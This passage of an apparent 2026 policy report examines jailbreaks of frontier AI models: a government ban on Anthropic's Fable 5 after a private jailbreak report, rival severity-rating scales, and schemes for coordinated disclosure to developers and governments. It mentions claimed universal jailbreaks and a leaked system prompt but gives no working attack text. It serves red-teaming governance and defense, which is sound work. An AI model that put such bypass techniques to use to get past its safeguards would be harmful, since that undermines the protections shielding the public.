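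Some officials may have wanted controls anyway. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given about 50 organisations outside a list approved by the administration access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The administration had also been fighting Anthropic for months over military use of its models, although Sacks denied any connection. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* offered another explanation, but *The Once and Future Fable 3* cited later reporting in The Verge that traced those concerns to a separate incident weeks earlier. If the Post is right, a similar report about a company on better terms with the White House might have led to a few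 phone calls rather than export controls.

### Was the order prudent?

Defenders of the order can point to Anthropic's own warning that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the public without strong safeguards. A trusted partner got past those safeguards within days, and on 12 June nobody could be sure how much further the technique would go. *The Once and Future Fable 3* sets out this argument before rejecting it, comparing the model to a bear that escapes from its cage and eats two flowers. The bear hasn't attacked anyone yet, but that is little comfort. Anthropic said that the problem was minor, but it had a commercial interest in saying so, and even neutral experts can underrate a flaw, as CAISI at first did with ChatGPT Agent. Defenders can also argue that people would recover from a few days without a chatbot but might not recover from a wave of attacks on banks.

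This is a good argument for a short suspension. *The Once and Future Fable 3* called the government's grounds "Obvious Nonsense" but still argued that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and disputed the reasons afterwards, so that companies would be in the habit of complying if a better-founded request came.

The argument grew weaker each day the model stayed off, because government experts could have run the test with unpatched software early on and either shown real uplift or ended the matter. Uncertainty about Fable 5's safeguards also does little to explain the ban on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went to organisations using it to repair important software. A worry about who those organisations were might explain that ban, but that worry is unrelated to the jailbreak.

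Moussouris also argued that no one can remove the ability described in the report without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches, so the order deprived defenders of a tool without taking anything from attackers. She expected foreign and open-weight models, which US export controls can't reach, to catch up within months. Danny Jenkins, the chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that a less powerful Claude model had been enough to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration that week. Anthropic objected that one narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and said that the same standard would stop every company from launching new models. Every model has narrow jailbreaks, so the second point is hard to dispute unless the standard applies only to models as capable as Mythos.

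The legal basis also looked doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raised the more basic question of whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

Based on what is publicly known, a request to pause for a few days would have been reasonable, but an 18-day ban on both models was out of proportion to the jailbreak. Officials may have had better evidence that they kept secret. If so, they could at least have said, without describing the technique, whether it had unlocked anything that weaker models couldn't do.

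### A private report with public consequences

A company, not a government tester, found the jailbreak, and it did not publish its findings. According to Herrera and Nolan, it told the developer first, as software security norms require. Those norms also give the developer weeks or months to respond, but Fable 5 had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent, and the government then set a 90-minute deadline. FAR.AI's public leaderboard recorded hundreds of universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 the following month and led to no known ban. Keeping a report private limits what attackers learn from it without restricting how a government responds.

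Secrecy also made the argument over how serious the jailbreak was almost impossible to follow. A group of security professionals signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report. Everyone else had to take the word of Anthropic, of an expert it had picked, or of officials who mostly wouldn't give their names. *The Once and Future Fable 3* suggested that the officials may have been confused too, because the finding had passed from researchers to a chief executive to a cabinet secretary and may have sounded more alarming each time.

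Amazon could have settled some of this by publishing the report, but that might have spread the technique while Fable 5 was still online. In hindsight, the danger was small. Moussouris publicly described the gist while the model was off, and other models did the same work without a bypass. But Amazon could not have counted on that in the first two days, and publishing a serious jailbreak would have been reckless.

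CAISI could also have taken a middle course by announcing how many flaws the model had found, whether people already knew about them, and whether weaker models could find them too. None of this would have helped an attacker. Anthropic did publish roughly these facts, but readers had good reason to want them from someone else. An agreed way of rating jailbreaks would also have helped, and Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google before the model returned.

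### What the ban changed for people who find jailbreaks

In its announcement of 30 June, Anthropic promised to give designated government agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with staff to help them test. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the new safeguards it builds in response, and share its threat reports with them before publication. The company said it would join the clearinghouse for software flaws set up under the president's June executive order and work towards a voluntary, industry-wide security standard. It offered computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.

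So anyone who reports a serious jailbreak to Anthropic should now expect the government to hear of it. That could help if the company is slow to act. Anthropic has also promised a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. But Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are "significant", and the ban gave it a strong reason to count few of them. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Kessler saw the effect more favourably, telling Congress that companies now know his bureau can restrict their models if they don't follow the voluntary process.

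Companies also learned from the case that they may be able to get a competitor's product taken offline by reporting a jailbreak to the right official. Every model has jailbreaks, so a government that acts on these reports without checking how serious they are will be easy to manipulate.

Soon after Fable 5 launched in June, Pliny the Liberator, an independent, pseudonymous researcher known for publicising jailbreaks, claimed to have got past its safeguards and obtained harmful material about hacking and chemistry. Pliny also published the model's supposed system prompt. Anthropic replied that the examples did not prove a real jailbreak, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

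In July, after the ban, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but decided to withhold it for fear of "more model bans". The claim may be exaggerated, as the June one perhaps was, and most security researchers would advise keeping the method from the public anyway. But Pliny's stated concern was the government's response rather than misuse by criminals, and it applies equally to confidential reports, since one led to the Fable 5 ban. If the jailbreak was real and Pliny told nobody how it worked, the developer could not fix it, and anyone else who discovered it could keep using it.

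## How can the severity of a jailbreak be judged?

The people who argued over Fable 5 had no agreed way to judge how severe a jailbreak was. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* Developers and governments therefore need to tell dangerous jailbreaks from trivial ones, and several groups have proposed severity scales.

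### Why a success rate is not enough

Testers most often publish a success rate, which measures how well the safeguards resist attack but not what an attacker gains by breaking them. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reported that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98 to 100% of the time in every field tested. The safeguards clearly failed, but a model too weak to help anyone cause harm could have the same score.

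A low success rate can also be misleading. Suppose one jailbreak gets Heron, the invented chatbot, to insult politicians in 95% of attempts, and another gets it to write a working attack on hospital software in 2%. Someone who tries the second jailbreak 100 times will probably get Heron to write the attack at least once, unless the developer bans the account first.

The success rate also depends on how testers count attempts. Gray Swan's 5.7% for one attempt on Gemini 4 Neon would be about 25% over five attempts, which is how UK AISI counted in 2024. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns against presenting "surface-level scores as complete measures of real-world risk". FAR.AI's leaderboard uses the attacker's cost instead of a success rate, which is more informative but still leaves out what the attacker gets for the money.

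### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. It is meant to let developers and governments discuss a jailbreak in the same terms. The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes.

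| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0 if it adds nothing | 4 if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | 0 if it works on a single software flaw | High if the same technique works on many |
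| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Low if it needs skilled prompting and many retries | High if it works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Full marks if it is public or very easy to find |

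Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak that only an expert prompter can operate might still produce work that impresses a professional hacker, so it would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

Capability gain also doesn't depend on how bad the request sounds. Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block every request for ransomware, but the gain would be zero if a jailbroken Fable 5 wrote ransomware no better than what attackers could get elsewhere. The gain is smaller if the model produces many wrong answers and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right ones.

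The rater scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, or "informational". Otherwise the rater adds up the four scores, and the total determines whether the jailbreak is CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the danger. If each point triples it, for example, a jailbreak that scores two points more than another for gain and one more for breadth is 27 times as dangerous (3 × 3 × 3). But a score of zero then leaves the danger unchanged instead of reducing it to nothing. A famous prompt that reliably unblocks many useless answers could get full marks on three other axes and look serious. Ending the scoring when the gain is zero prevents this.

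After the calculation, the rater may raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The jailbreak has already produced something dangerous, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no fix in prospect.
- The jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with other unfixed problems.

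The first reason matters because the axes reward general techniques, while a single answer can sometimes do great damage.

### Log4Shell and the Amazon report

Anthropic illustrates the scale with the Log4Shell software flaw. In its example, if someone had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw in December 2021, and no other tool could have found it, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. Jailbreaking a present-day model into finding Log4Shell rates CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw and the gain is zero. A CJS level needs a date because the rating for the same model behavior can change over time.

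The Amazon researchers' finding on Fable 5 is harder to rate. CNAS (2026), a think tank, wrote on 26 June that the finding's exact severity "remains contested". Anthropic maintained that weaker models could find the same flaws and reproduce the exploit code. If Anthropic is right, the capability gain was zero and the finding was CJS-0, however easily the technique worked.

*The Once and Future Fable 3* proposed a test on unpatched software. If Fable 5 found flaws in that test that the weaker models missed, that would be the best evidence against that score. Evidence about reliability could also change the score. If the weaker models reported the same flaws among hundreds of false alarms and Fable 5 did not, Fable 5 would save an expert a lot of time, which the scale counts as a gain.

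If the gain were above zero, the other axes would also matter. The researchers had to carry out several manual steps, which suggests a low score for ease of weaponization. Amazon had kept the technique from the public, which suggests a low score for discoverability. But CNAS wrote that, according to the reports that reached officials, researchers at "several other companies" had also jailbroken the model. If they independently found the same technique within days of the launch, it was easy to find and should have scored higher on discoverability, even though nobody had published it.

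Nobody outside the government could have given a reliable score on 12 June, because the comparisons took time. Giving a range would have been more honest, such as "CJS-0 if other models can do this on new code, perhaps CJS-3 if they can't". Officials could also have used the range to decide which test to run first.

### Publishing a jailbreak can raise its score

Suppose, for simplicity, that every axis runs from 0 to 4. A tester finds a jailbreak of Heron and tells only Heron's maker, Northmere. The jailbreak scores 2 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, 3 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability, a total of 7. If the tester then posts the prompts online, Heron stays the same, but discoverability rises to 4 and the total to 11.

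A tester deciding whether to publish a jailbreak method should score it as if it were already public, since its current score may be low only because the method is secret. The current score is more useful to Northmere, which has to decide how urgently to work on a fix.

Headline results should barely affect discoverability, but naming the class of technique could raise it.

Publication can't raise the score of a jailbreak with no capability gain, because the rater stops before scoring discoverability. If Anthropic was right about Amazon's report, publishing it would have been fairly safe by this measure. But that holds only if Anthropic was also right about what the technique could do on code beyond Amazon's examples.

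To give a confidential report a zero, a rater also has to trust that the person who found the jailbreak will keep quiet and that nobody else has found it. Developers know little about whether others have found it, and they benefit from assuming that nobody has.

### 0DIN's scale

0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, has an older scale that treats severity quite differently. 0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* calculates a score from 0 to 10:

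JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested developers whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models. RT, or "retargetability", is the share of forbidden subjects the jailbreak works on. FD, or fidelity, is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five developers, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with answers of 80% quality, so it scores 6.95.

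The formula leaves less to the rater's judgement than Anthropic's draft, so two people with the same test results should get the same number. It also includes how many companies have the problem, which someone coordinating repairs would want to know. 0DIN doesn't accept a jailbreak that works only on Grok, Mistral's models or Cohere's Command R, because it considers these models too easy to jailbreak.

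But the formula doesn't account for what people can already find elsewhere. One of 0DIN's tests asks for text from a famous novel, so even a perfect answer could give users only what they can already read in the book. The formula's rankings can therefore be a poor measure of danger. A jailbreak that gets half-useful answers from every model on every subject scores 8.5. One that gets perfect answers on how to attack a power grid, but works only on that subject and on a single model, scores 3.65 (with one of five developers and one of ten models affected, and no retargetability). Under Anthropic's draft, the power grid jailbreak could well be the more severe of the two.

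0DIN's score doesn't change when someone publishes the jailbreak, so it avoids the circularity in Anthropic's draft. But it doesn't reflect that a method has become more urgent to fix because thousands of people now have it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety, proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compared it to CVSS and listed three factors in the headline: capability gains, scope and how easy jailbreaks are to deploy. These closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft, but discoverability isn't listed. If the Forum has left it out, publishing a jailbreak would not change its rating, and users of the rating would have to consider separately how many people already had the method.

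The Forum's membership gives the proposal some weight. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in its 2023 announcements and records that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Quartz (2026) named three of these members, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as Anthropic's partners on the July draft, so the two proposals probably developed together. But membership doesn't commit a company to using the scale. As of September 2026, the page showed no announcement that SpaceXAI or DeepSeek had joined, and testers have found both companies' models easy to jailbreak.

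### Can developers grade their own flaws?

Resilient Cyber argues that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers already dispute the severity of outside findings. The rule against lowering a score gives limited protection because it applies only after the initial calculation. A developer that wanted a low score could rate the capability gain as zero, and the other three axes would then not count.

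A claim of zero gain is easy to test, because anyone with the report can give the same task to another model and see whether it succeeds. A company that has to state four scores also reveals more of its reasoning than one that just calls a jailbreak minor. But hardly anyone had the Amazon report, so these checks work only if somebody independent, such as CAISI or UK AISI, receives the method and scores it too.

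Resilient Cyber recommends handing the work instead to a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP is developing a broader scale, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which also covers problems such as poisoned training data. The project's founding members come from NIST, the National Security Agency, Anthropic, Google and other organisations. Resilient Cyber's author is also a founding member, and so has a stake in the recommendation. The companies may prefer to keep control. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three were planning a standards body without government oversight, to launch by early 2027.

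### What counts as an existing tool?

People can reasonably disagree about which existing tools belong in the baseline for capability gain. Scanners and open-weight models clearly do. A rival's closed chatbot that gives the same help only after a jailbreak is a less clear case. If such chatbots count, five companies with equally weak safeguards could each point to the other four, and a jailbreak of any of the five would be scored as adding no capability.

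A moving baseline can also hide gradual change. Suppose each new model, once jailbroken, is 10% more useful to hackers than the best tool before it, and raters treat 10% as too small to count. After ten releases, the best tool is 2.6 times as useful to hackers as at the start (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6), yet no jailbreak has scored above zero. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this problem "risk creep". A fixed baseline avoids risk creep but could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The Forum considered the choice an open question.

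The moving baseline is usually better for deciding what to do about a single jailbreak, because blocking help that attackers can easily get elsewhere mostly inconveniences defenders. Governments worried about the overall trend could ask for a second score, measured against the tools available at a fixed date, such as January 2026.

### Beyond hacking

The draft covers only hacking, which is a serious gap because biology is the subject several companies protect best. The four axes would still make sense for biology, but capability gain would be much harder to score. A tester can run exploit code on an isolated computer to see whether it works, but nobody can responsibly make a pathogen to check a chatbot's instructions. CSIS also notes that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce an advanced laboratory. A biology scale would therefore have to rely more on expert judgement and on studies of harmless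 laboratory tasks.

Anthropic can fairly reply that it called the draft an early one and started where evidence is easiest to get. A combined scale might be worse if it made a CJS-3 for hacking seem as dangerous as a "3" for biological weapons.

### The lessons of CVSS

CVSS gave software companies a common way to describe the severity of flaws, but many organisations misused it. A CVSS base score describes how bad a flaw could be in principle. It doesn't show whether anyone is attacking the flaw or whether a particular organisation is exposed to it. For years, US federal agencies and many companies used these scores to decide what to repair first. According to Resilient Cyber, research showed that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone reduced risk no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair rules with a decision process that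 considers more context.

Another system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that organisations using it can cover the same amount of risk with an eighth of the repair work. That is plausible, because attackers ignore most flaws.

Anthropic's draft partly avoids the mistake by including discoverability and comparing a jailbreak with existing tools. But it doesn't measure whether attackers are using the jailbreak. An equivalent of EPSS would need records of real attempts, which for closed models are mostly in the developers' own logs.

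Resilient Cyber also wants a score to reflect where the model is running, since a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers is more dangerous than a jailbroken customer-service bot. Where the model runs matters to a business deciding how much access to give its own agent, but it matters less when an attacker only wants instructions, because someone with a jailbreak for a widely sold model can open an account and use it there. A single CJS level can't serve both purposes, and a hospital that used one to set its agent's permissions would repeat the mistake that agencies made with CVSS.

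## Who should be told what, and when?

A severity rating shows how urgently a developer should fix a jailbreak, but whoever found it still has to decide whom to tell. The main proposals largely agree that the developer should get the working method first, that other affected developers should hear quickly, and that the public should learn something once there is a fix or a deadline has passed. They differ on who should settle disputes and whether governments should receive the report, and none of them can force a company to act.

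### Is the report valid?

In September 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published principles for programmes that invite outsiders to report "safeguard bypasses", their term for jailbreaks. The post, UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, looked at how far software security's methods could help. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* listed the main principles:

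- The programme should have a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success.
- The developer should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders.
- Reports should be easy to track and reproduce.

The agencies also warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work. Rowe added in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that a company needs mature security processes first, or it may mishandle the reports it receives.

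This is sensible advice about running a programme, but the agencies asked for more research on the hardest questions: how public such programmes should be, how to judge severity, and what to do about attacks that work on several companies' models.

The finder and the developer may also disagree about whether the model did anything wrong. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed settling this with the model card, a document in which a developer describes its model. The card would state what the whole product is for and which problems are out of scope, and a "flaw" would be any unexpected behaviour outside those limits. The finder would submit prompts and answers, and the developer would check that they are genuine and contradict the card. If the developer rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could look at confidential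 company data that the finder is not allowed to see.

Cattell and colleagues also want the system to keep the evidence for each accepted report and retest it periodically, since a fault fixed in one version can return in the next. That would help with disputes like the one between David Kuszmar and Anthropic over a supposedly resolved jailbreak.

The scheme's weakness is that the company writes the card. One sample scope statement describes a language model with "no protections" and rules out reports of prompt attacks. A developer that didn't want jailbreak reports could write something similar. Cattell and colleagues would expand the scope to cover any use that becomes common enough, but that wouldn't add requests about chemical weapons, which few users make. A law or a large customer would have to require that such requests always be in scope.

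### The trial at DEF CON

One of the scheme's creators wrote in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* that the original paper had not discussed the scheme's drawbacks, mostly because nobody had tested it. It was tested in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) wrote in *To Err is AI* that 495 participants submitted 200 reports on Ai2's OLMo model, which the organisers had combined with a filter called WildGuard. The judges paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

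Most participants tried to get past the safeguards, and many submitted a single prompt that had worked, but the judges wanted evidence of a general failure. They introduced a $50 prize for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for systematic ones, but participants could mass-produce the single examples. At the end of the first day, the judges stopped paying for single jailbreaks. One security engineer found this frustrating, then learned to demonstrate general failures and left with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues thought the engineer would have given up without the early $50 payments, so small prizes may be worth offering if they are limited.

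The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, which prevented participants from reporting only their successes. Without such a record, someone who tries a jailbreak 200 times could show about four alarming screenshots even if it works only 2% of the time. The judges also found that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo in an unexpectedly permissive way, which made jailbreaks easier. A report can therefore reveal a fault in how a company assembled its product rather than in the model.

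The trial was a much weaker test of the independent panel. The judges came from OLMo's own safety programme, and volunteers helped participants make their case. The developer had also invited the reports, so the event showed little about how a company would treat unwanted ones. McGregor and colleagues still considered it an open question what to disclose, when to disclose it, and what the developer must fix.

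### Reaching everyone affected

The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) described universal jailbreaks as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". A 2025 paper led by Shayne Longpre, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, called for a standard report form, legal protection for outside testers and shared infrastructure for distributing reports. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) described how recipients might subscribe to reports by label, so that Meta could receive every report labelled "Llama 3.3" and a government agency every report about cybersecurity.

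FLARE-AI, the single reporting form from Longpre's group, is a first attempt to build this. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form refers the person to the authorities and doesn't accept the material, since even possessing it may be a crime. Other reports need only six answers, though people can give up to 30 if they want to add detail.

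FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default. The finder downloads the report and chooses who receives it. Longpre and colleagues recognised that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. The disadvantage is that no intermediary tracks whether recipients respond. The system was still a demonstration when it launched on 1 July 2026 and could deliver reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

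Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, check submitters' identities, and rate every jailbreak on the same scale. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo. Once the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish and would pay them a bounty funded by the developers. It would also publish statistics on the number and severity of jailbreaks and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

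These statistics could be the most valuable part of the proposal, because they would include problems that were fixed quietly as well as the failures that researchers complain about in public. However, the clearinghouse would depend on funding from the companies it rated, and it would hold the kind of collection that FLARE-AI avoids.

Until a clearinghouse exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to make four changes themselves. Non-disclosure agreements should cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers warn governments and other developers. They should also let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Developers should publish the criteria they use to rate jailbreaks, and preferably let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a company overrules the expert, its leaders should have to approve the decision, and the company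 should include it in published statistics. Reporting programmes should run all year and cover more kinds of harm. Companies should also regularly share jailbreak data with each other. An agreement brokered by the Frontier Model Forum already allows its members to do this.

| Proposal | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public learns | Legal protection | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
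| NCSC and UK AISI | The developer | None in the main principles | Left open | None in the main principles | None |
| Cattell and colleagues | The developer, then a panel on appeal | 90 days, in an example | Recognised flaws | Modelled on software disclosure | The panel can overrule a rejection |
| Longpre and colleagues, in both papers | Everyone affected, chosen by the finder in FLARE-AI | None in FLARE-AI | Up to the finder | Safe harbour for good-faith research | None |
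| Barton-Cooper and Gleave | All affected developers and relevant governments | A limited embargo of unstated length | A general account and statistics | Narrower non-disclosure agreements | Bad publicity |

### What researchers hold back now

Without an agreed system, researchers make their own rules. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) catalogues 41 weaknesses in how language models handle untrusted material, most of them backed by tests on models from DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. The public version includes the scoring rules and edited prompts, and replaces sensitive commands and file locations in the models' answers with placeholders. Schwarz contacted the affected developers, who can see the full transcripts in confidence, as can reviewers.

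Schwarz also offered recipients a cryptographic commitment, a sort of digital fingerprint of the full archive, so they could confirm that they all received the same unaltered files. A government tester could publish such a fingerprint with a headline result. If the developer later disputed the finding, the tester could show the evidence to an independent expert and prove that it hadn't changed since publication.

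*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports that four of 15 automated conversations with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI led to jailbreaks. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the exact prompts and two of the five harmful requests, but offered them to researchers on request. Owiredu-Ashley published without warning the developers, because the general techniques were already in the literature.

That explanation isn't very convincing. If the exact prompts could help attackers, as Owiredu-Ashley believed, they could also help the developers train a classifier. The Ben-Gurion researchers found that a well-known technique can still work. Notifying three companies would have taken little effort. Withholding the prompts may also have achieved less than it seems, since *ADVERSA* lists the AI model that wrote them among the tools it releases.

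### Legal protection and legal duties

Testing a chatbot for jailbreaks usually breaks its terms of use, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak is also admitting to a violation. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test and report in good faith. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) noted that more than 350 researchers and advocates had called for a safe harbour in an open letter in March 2024, and compared it to the protection software security testers already receive. Each promise binds only the company that makes it, so researchers who test several companies' chatbots need one from each, and even then they could still face criminal prosecution.

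The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the most specific rule. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test responsibly and follow the company's disclosure policy. That policy can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. A longer delay is possible in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a serious risk. This exception could easily cover a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to answer questions about chemical weapons, but it would be hard to justify using it for a jailbreak's success rate.

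California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is binding but has less to do with jailbreaks. Developers of the most advanced models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These are events such as deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, so a jailbreak that a tester finds and reports would not normally count. Large developers must also say how much outside evaluators helped assess a model's risks, but they don't have to list the jailbreaks those evaluators found. The law protects employees who report dangers, but not outside researchers who do the same.

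In the United States, CAISI's testing agreements with developers are voluntary, and there seems to be no public deadline for fixing or publishing what the tests find.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second arrangement. It told officials to design a framework under which developers could give the government early access to some advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Pillsbury, a law firm, said access could last up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported that the order gives no specifics on safety testing. Senator Josh Hawley supported the order but wanted legislation that went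 further, according to Roll Call (2026).

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the Treasury would set it up to find and confirm flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a different kind of clearinghouse in mind. This one could perhaps take on jailbreaks as well, but it would need different expertise and rules, because jailbreaks rarely have a patch to distribute.

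The confidentiality protections may limit what the government can publish about a model it has tested early. Outsiders can't tell, because the framework was still secret in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, said it was unknown whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI might have to wait to test some American models, and a jailbreak it could have found before launch might reach the public.

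### What is different about government testers?

Government testers sometimes get help that attackers don't, such as seeing how close a failed attempt came to fooling a classifier. An ordinary attacker may be unable to find a jailbreak that was found with this help, so reporting that it took seven hours could make the safeguards look weaker than they are. The tester should publish the test conditions along with the time. It should also be especially careful about naming the class of technique, because that could reveal something it learned in confidence.

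Testers also depend on developers' goodwill, which makes each decision to publish awkward. One solution is to agree before testing on what will be published and when. Suppose UK AISI and Northmere, a fictional company that makes the chatbot Heron, agree that the institute will publish the success rate of jailbreaks against Heron 30 days after launch, whatever it is. Publishing would then no longer be a hostile act, and readers wouldn't have to wonder why a result was missing. Northmere could refuse these terms, but if every other company accepted them, customers could draw conclusions from its refusal too.

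Testing bodies also need a rule on reporting jailbreaks because governments may be tempted to keep some for spying. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign computer systems, decides which models the early-access framework covers. If a testing body doesn't report every jailbreak to the developer, it could name the official who approves the exceptions and publish the number of exceptions each year.

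The press treats a government's finding as more authoritative than a hobbyist's, so careless wording does more damage. Some coverage of UK AISI's 2024 tests overstated the results. When a government publishes a headline result, it should state alongside it which requests the testers tried, how many attempts they made, and whether the developer has since fixed the jailbreak.

The suspicion that politics decides who gets named is harder to remove because CAISI has focused on Chinese models. CAISI could publish results for every major model above a set level of capability, using the same attacks on each and saying whether it tested the model alone or the finished product. If Chinese models were easier to jailbreak, it could still say so, and readers would have more reason to believe it.

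### A disclosure procedure

The proposals and current practice suggest the following procedure, though no single proposal contains all of it.

1. Verify the jailbreak. The tester repeats it on a fixed set of requests, records the failures as well as the successes, and checks that the answers aren't invented. If possible, someone else repeats the test.
2. Rate its severity. The tester compares the answers with what weaker models and other tools can provide, and rates the jailbreak as if the method were already public.
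3. Tell every affected developer. Each one gets the working method through a secure channel, preferably on the same day. For a dangerous jailbreak, this shouldn't wait until the rating is final.
4. Set a deadline. The 30 business days in the EU code are a reasonable starting point, and the tester and developer should agree on what counts as a fix.
5. Publish the headline result. When the deadline arrives, the tester names the models and says whether the jailbreak still works, even if a developer hasn't fixed it.
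6. Release the method late or never. The tester waits until the jailbreak no longer works on any major model, and keeps the method private if it could still give expert help with serious harm.

The last step reduces what other researchers can check, but vetted researchers could still get the full evidence in confidence, as Schwarz's reviewers did.

#### A flaw that one developer can fix

Suppose one part of Heron's app sends answers to users without passing them through the classifier. A tester reports this to Northmere, whose engineers correct the setting in two days. The tester confirms the fix, and Northmere adds the attack to the tests it runs on each new version. At the deadline, the tester announces that Heron had a universal jailbreak and that Northmere fixed it in two days.

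The procedure works well here. Northmere gets some credit for its speed, and the tester can eventually publish the method because it relied on a mistake that no longer exists. The tester only needs to check first that other companies haven't made the same mistake.

#### A flaw that all developers share

Now suppose a technique works on Heron and four competitors' chatbots. The tester sends it to all five companies. By the deadline, three have blocked it and two haven't.

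The tester could extend the embargo, but secrets are hard to keep in large groups. If five companies each share the method with 20 employees, and each employee has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given month, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% in the first month and 26% over three months (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26). Telling more developers and governments increases the chance of a leak.

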